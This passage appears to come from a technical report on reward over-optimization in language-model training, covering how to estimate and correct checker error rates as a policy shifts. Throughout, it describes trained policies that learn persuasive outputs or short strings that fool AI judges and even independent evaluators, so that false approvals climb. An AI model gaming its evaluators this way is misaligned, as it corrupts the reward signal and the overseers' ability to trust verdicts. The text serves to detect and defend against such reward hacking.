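The general problem is known as reward over-optimization. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023) found that as training raises the score from a learned reward model, true quality first improves and then declines. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the problem to reward models that extrapolate wrongly beyond their training data, which it attributes to noisy labels and the tendency of networks to rely on shortcuts such as length. A loss correction can remove the average effect of random flips on the pairs in the dataset, but it doesn't determine how the reward model scores outputs unlike any in those pairs.

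In 2017, Everitt and colleagues analysed corrupted reward channels, in which the reward an agent observes can differ from the true one. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, a few corrupted states can make an agent perform almost as badly as possible. The agent seeks the highest observed reward, so it can end up spending most of its time in states that were rare when it started. Random errors with constant rates don't have this effect because no output earns more than others with the same true label.

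The theory behind the robust DPO loss (rDPO) accounts for changing outputs through a coverage condition. The error bound of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues includes a factor κ, which is a worst-case comparison of how much a feature varies under a trained policy and how much it varies under the starting policy.

For a single yes-or-no feature present in a share p of outputs, the variance is p(1 − p). If 1 percent of the starting policy's outputs have the feature and half of a trained policy's outputs could have it, κ is 0.25/0.0099, or about 25. The required number of pairs grows in proportion to κ, so the team needs about 25 times as many pairs as it would if half of the starting outputs already had the feature. If no starting output has the feature, κ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

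Even with good coverage, the proof doesn't apply to the persuasive example, because it also assumes that all pairs have the same flip rate. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO won't necessarily reach the best policy, because its pairs come from the starting policy.

The flip rate ε of a fixed dataset stays the same while DPO changes the policy. If the team collects new pairs from the trained policy, it needs a new estimate of ε, because two answers from the same improved model may be closer in quality than those in the original pairs, which would make raters' mistakes more common.

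### Reweighting the old labels

Importance weighting is meant to update the estimates without new verification. It multiplies the weight of each verified output by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Among bad outputs in the persuasive example, each persuasive one gets a weight of 0.60/0.05 = 12, and each plain one gets 0.40/0.95 = 0.42.

Suppose the old sample contains 400 truly bad outputs, including 20 persuasive ones. If the checker approved 16 of those 20 and 38 of the other 380, the weighted rate is

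(16 × 12 + 38 × 0.42)/400 = 0.52,

which is correct. But most of the estimate now depends on 20 outputs. The weighted sample is worth only about 54 equally weighted outputs, and the margin of error grows from 0.03 to 0.11.

In practice the weights are much more extreme, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the current policy makes each of 500 tokens 1 percent more likely, the weight is 1.01^500, or about 145. A few outputs can then dominate the estimate.

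Weighting fails for outputs that are absent from the old data. If one bad output in 1,000 used to be persuasive, a sample of 400 bad outputs has a 67 percent chance of containing no persuasive ones. In that case, the weighted estimate would be about 0.10 whatever the policy now writes, and its small margin of error would be misleading. The average weight could still reveal the problem, since it should be about 1 but would drop to about 0.4 if 60 percent of bad outputs were now of a kind missing from the sample. In long responses, extreme weights can hide this drop.

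The team could also retrain the reward model with these weights, so that it fits best on the kinds of output the current policy writes. This off-policy correction has the same limits, since weighting can't supply labels for outputs that were never in the data. It also leaves the wrong labels in place. The labels approve 80 percent of persuasive bad outputs, and giving these outputs more weight makes the reward model learn that approval rate more accurately. If the team corrects the loss with a single updated flip rate, the model will still learn to score these outputs at about 0.74.

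### Verifying fresh outputs on a schedule

The reliable alternative is to verify outputs from the current policy. The team should check approved outputs more often than rejected ones, because false positives occur only among approved outputs and training makes them more common. If the reward is continuous, the team can draw most of the sample from the highest-scoring outputs. It then weights each verified output by the inverse of its selection probability, as in the original trusted subset.

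Suppose the policy has written 10,000 outputs since the last check, of which 6,000 are truly good. With ρ0 = 0.135 and ρ1 = 0.10, the checker approved 5,940 and rejected 4,060. The team verifies 300 approved outputs and finds 27 bad ones, then verifies 100 rejected outputs and finds 15 good ones. Each approved output stands for 19.8 others and each rejected one for 40.6, which gives

ρ0 = (27 × 19.8) / (27 × 19.8 + 85 × 40.6) = 0.134.

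The margin of error is 0.043, compared with 0.053 for a plain random sample of 400. The estimated share of good outputs is also more precise, at ±3.4 points instead of ±4.8. The margin on ρ1 is slightly larger than with random sampling.

The team should compare error rates by group, as it did before training. It can find candidate groups without any verification by looking for output features that have become much more common, since training is pushing the policy toward them. It should also separate prompts by how often the starting policy succeeded, because persuasion increases reward most where good answers are rare.

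The groups can remain useful throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit into three types. In the first, the answer met only a few parts of a criterion that had several. In the second, the judge credited a claim that the answer only implied. In the third, the judge accepted a related idea instead of the one required. Each type made up about a third of the errors, and the proportions barely changed during training. But the agent in *Gaia2* found a weakness that the developers had not anticipated.

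Frequent checks catch changes sooner but are more expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel recheck answers to 300 prompts every 25 steps, which is affordable with AI judges but not with experts. The arithmetic policies reached a false positive rate near 1 by step 50. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with eight planted judge biases, in which policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six and never exploited the other two. Early checks are therefore the most urgent, but later ones are still necessary.

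A budget for a run of 500 steps might look like this, assuming that a reliable verdict takes 30 minutes:

| Stage | Outputs verified | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, 1,000 random outputs | 1,000 | 500 |
| Steps 25, 50, 100, 200, 350 and 500, with 300 approved and 100 rejected outputs each time | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Reserve for investigating one suspicious group | 600 | 300 |
| **Total** | 4,000 | 2,000 |

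Wen and colleagues paid evaluators up to $9 for a confident, correct verdict on a program within ten minutes. At that rate, $54 an hour, the budget would be about $108,000. Cutting the time per verdict to ten minutes would save two thirds of this, but their evaluators were wrong 31 to 46 percent of the time with that limit.

With six rounds of testing, the team should divide the usual 5 percent threshold by six to limit false alarms. Each round would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 9 to 18 percent in the share of approved outputs that are bad. In the example, the share reaches 18 percent when persuasive outputs make up a little over a quarter of bad ones. The budget is large enough to detect a serious problem, but too small to reliably detect one that is just beginning.

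### Online appeals

Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate ρ1 automatically at every training step. A rule-based program checks each mathematical answer, and each rejected answer has a 10 percent chance of going to TinyV, a small language model trained to recognise correct answers that rules miss. The number of rejections that TinyV overturns, divided by 0.1, estimates the number of false negatives. The rate is then

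ρ1 = false negatives / (false negatives + accepted answers),

apart from tiny constants that prevent division by zero.

For example, a step in their setup produces 1,024 answers. If the rules accept 600, about 42 of the 424 rejected answers, a tenth, go to TinyV. If TinyV overturns 11 of those rejections, the estimate is 110 false negatives and ρ1 = 110/710 = 0.155. If it overturned 8 or 14 instead, ρ1 would be 0.12 or 0.19. To reduce this noise, the method keeps a running estimate, giving 90 percent of the weight to its previous value and 10 percent to the new step's estimate. The running estimate takes about seven steps to absorb half of a sudden change.

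The forward correction then uses the running estimate. The table shows average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rules only | TinyV as the judge | Rules with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
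| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Combining appeals with the correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than using the rules alone. The overhead was small, at about 8,300 calls to TinyV for the smaller Qwen model. On pass@8, the combination was better for two models and slightly worse for the other two.

It isn't clear that tracking ρ1 produced these gains, because the forward correction uses ρ1 only to shift every reward by the same amount, and Cai and colleagues didn't test a fixed shift for comparison. Appeals without the correction did worse than the rules alone on three of the four models, so recovering wrongly rejected answers doesn't explain the improvement.

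The method's more serious weakness under policy shift is that it rechecks only rejected answers and treats every accepted one as correct. In the example with persuasive outputs, 10,000 outputs include 600 false negatives and, at the start, 5,940 approved outputs. Even with a perfect appeals judge, the estimate of ρ1 would be 600/(600 + 5,940) = 0.092. After persuasive outputs reach 60 percent of bad ones, the checker approves 7,480 outputs and the estimate falls to 0.074. The real ρ1 is 0.10 throughout, so the checker appears to improve even though it is approving more bad outputs.

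The assumption is reasonable for some rule-based checkers. Cai and colleagues tested checkers on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to 500 mathematics problems. The rules rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An AI judge accepted 168 wrong answers, so appeals of this kind would be unsafe if an AI judge were the main checker.

A team can fix this by sending a random sample of approved outputs to a second verifier. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends having a panel that the policy never trained against check the approved outputs, and reporting how many the panel rejects. It warns that training moves outputs towards the region where the verifier is wrong, so a one-time correction stops working.

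The trained model's outputs can also fool an independent panel. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to produce outputs that also deceived the stronger judge used as the standard, and the evaluators fooled in Wen and colleagues' study had no role in training. The verifiers' error rate g can therefore rise along with ρ0. To limit this, the team needs to base its verdicts on evidence that a persuasive answer can't influence, such as hidden software tests or the original source of a claim.

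### When to stop or retrain

The verified share of good outputs should determine when to stop training. If that share falls while the observed reward keeps rising, the team should stop and go back to the checkpoint with the best verified results. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the training reward didn't help identify that checkpoint, because it was still rising near the end.

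They also propose a warning signal that needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes answers with the scoring criteria in view, and the researchers measure how much less likely the same answers are when the criteria are hidden. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The signal could serve as an alarm between rounds of verification, but only for rewards based on written criteria.

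The signal also can't detect faults in the criteria. In medicine, with the strong judge, evaluators using the criteria preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts, but the same evaluators without the criteria preferred the original on 78.4 percent. This problem would remain even if the error rate measured against the criteria were zero, so each verification round should include some judgments of the whole answer.

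If one group of outputs causes the rise in ρ0, the team could give that group its own rate, using one of the methods for estimating rates per example. This works best when the checker is still fairly accurate on that group. With 300 verified persuasive bad outputs, the approval rate of 0.80 has a margin of error of 0.045. Even if ρ1 is known exactly, the divisor could be from 0.055 to 0.145, so the correction would multiply rewards by between 7 and 18. Improving the checker is safer when the divisor is this uncertain.

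Trusted verdicts can also replace the faulty checker's on some training steps. In the arithmetic experiments, when a perfect checker was used once every ten steps, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Runs that would have collapsed needed it every other step. In most cases, the faulty checker's false positive rate still rose to 1, because the model kept the pattern that fooled the checker and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. This is another reason not to stop a run because of ρ0 alone.

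Retraining the checker on its newly discovered mistakes can work well for a while. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that searched for short strings that fooled an AI judge, then retrained the judge on them. During later training, the average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs that had collapsed because of false positives collapsed again. But a new search found other strings that the retrained judges accepted 9 to 31 percent of the time. A retrained checker therefore needs its own trusted subset, drawn from the current policy's outputs, before the team uses the checker for rewards.
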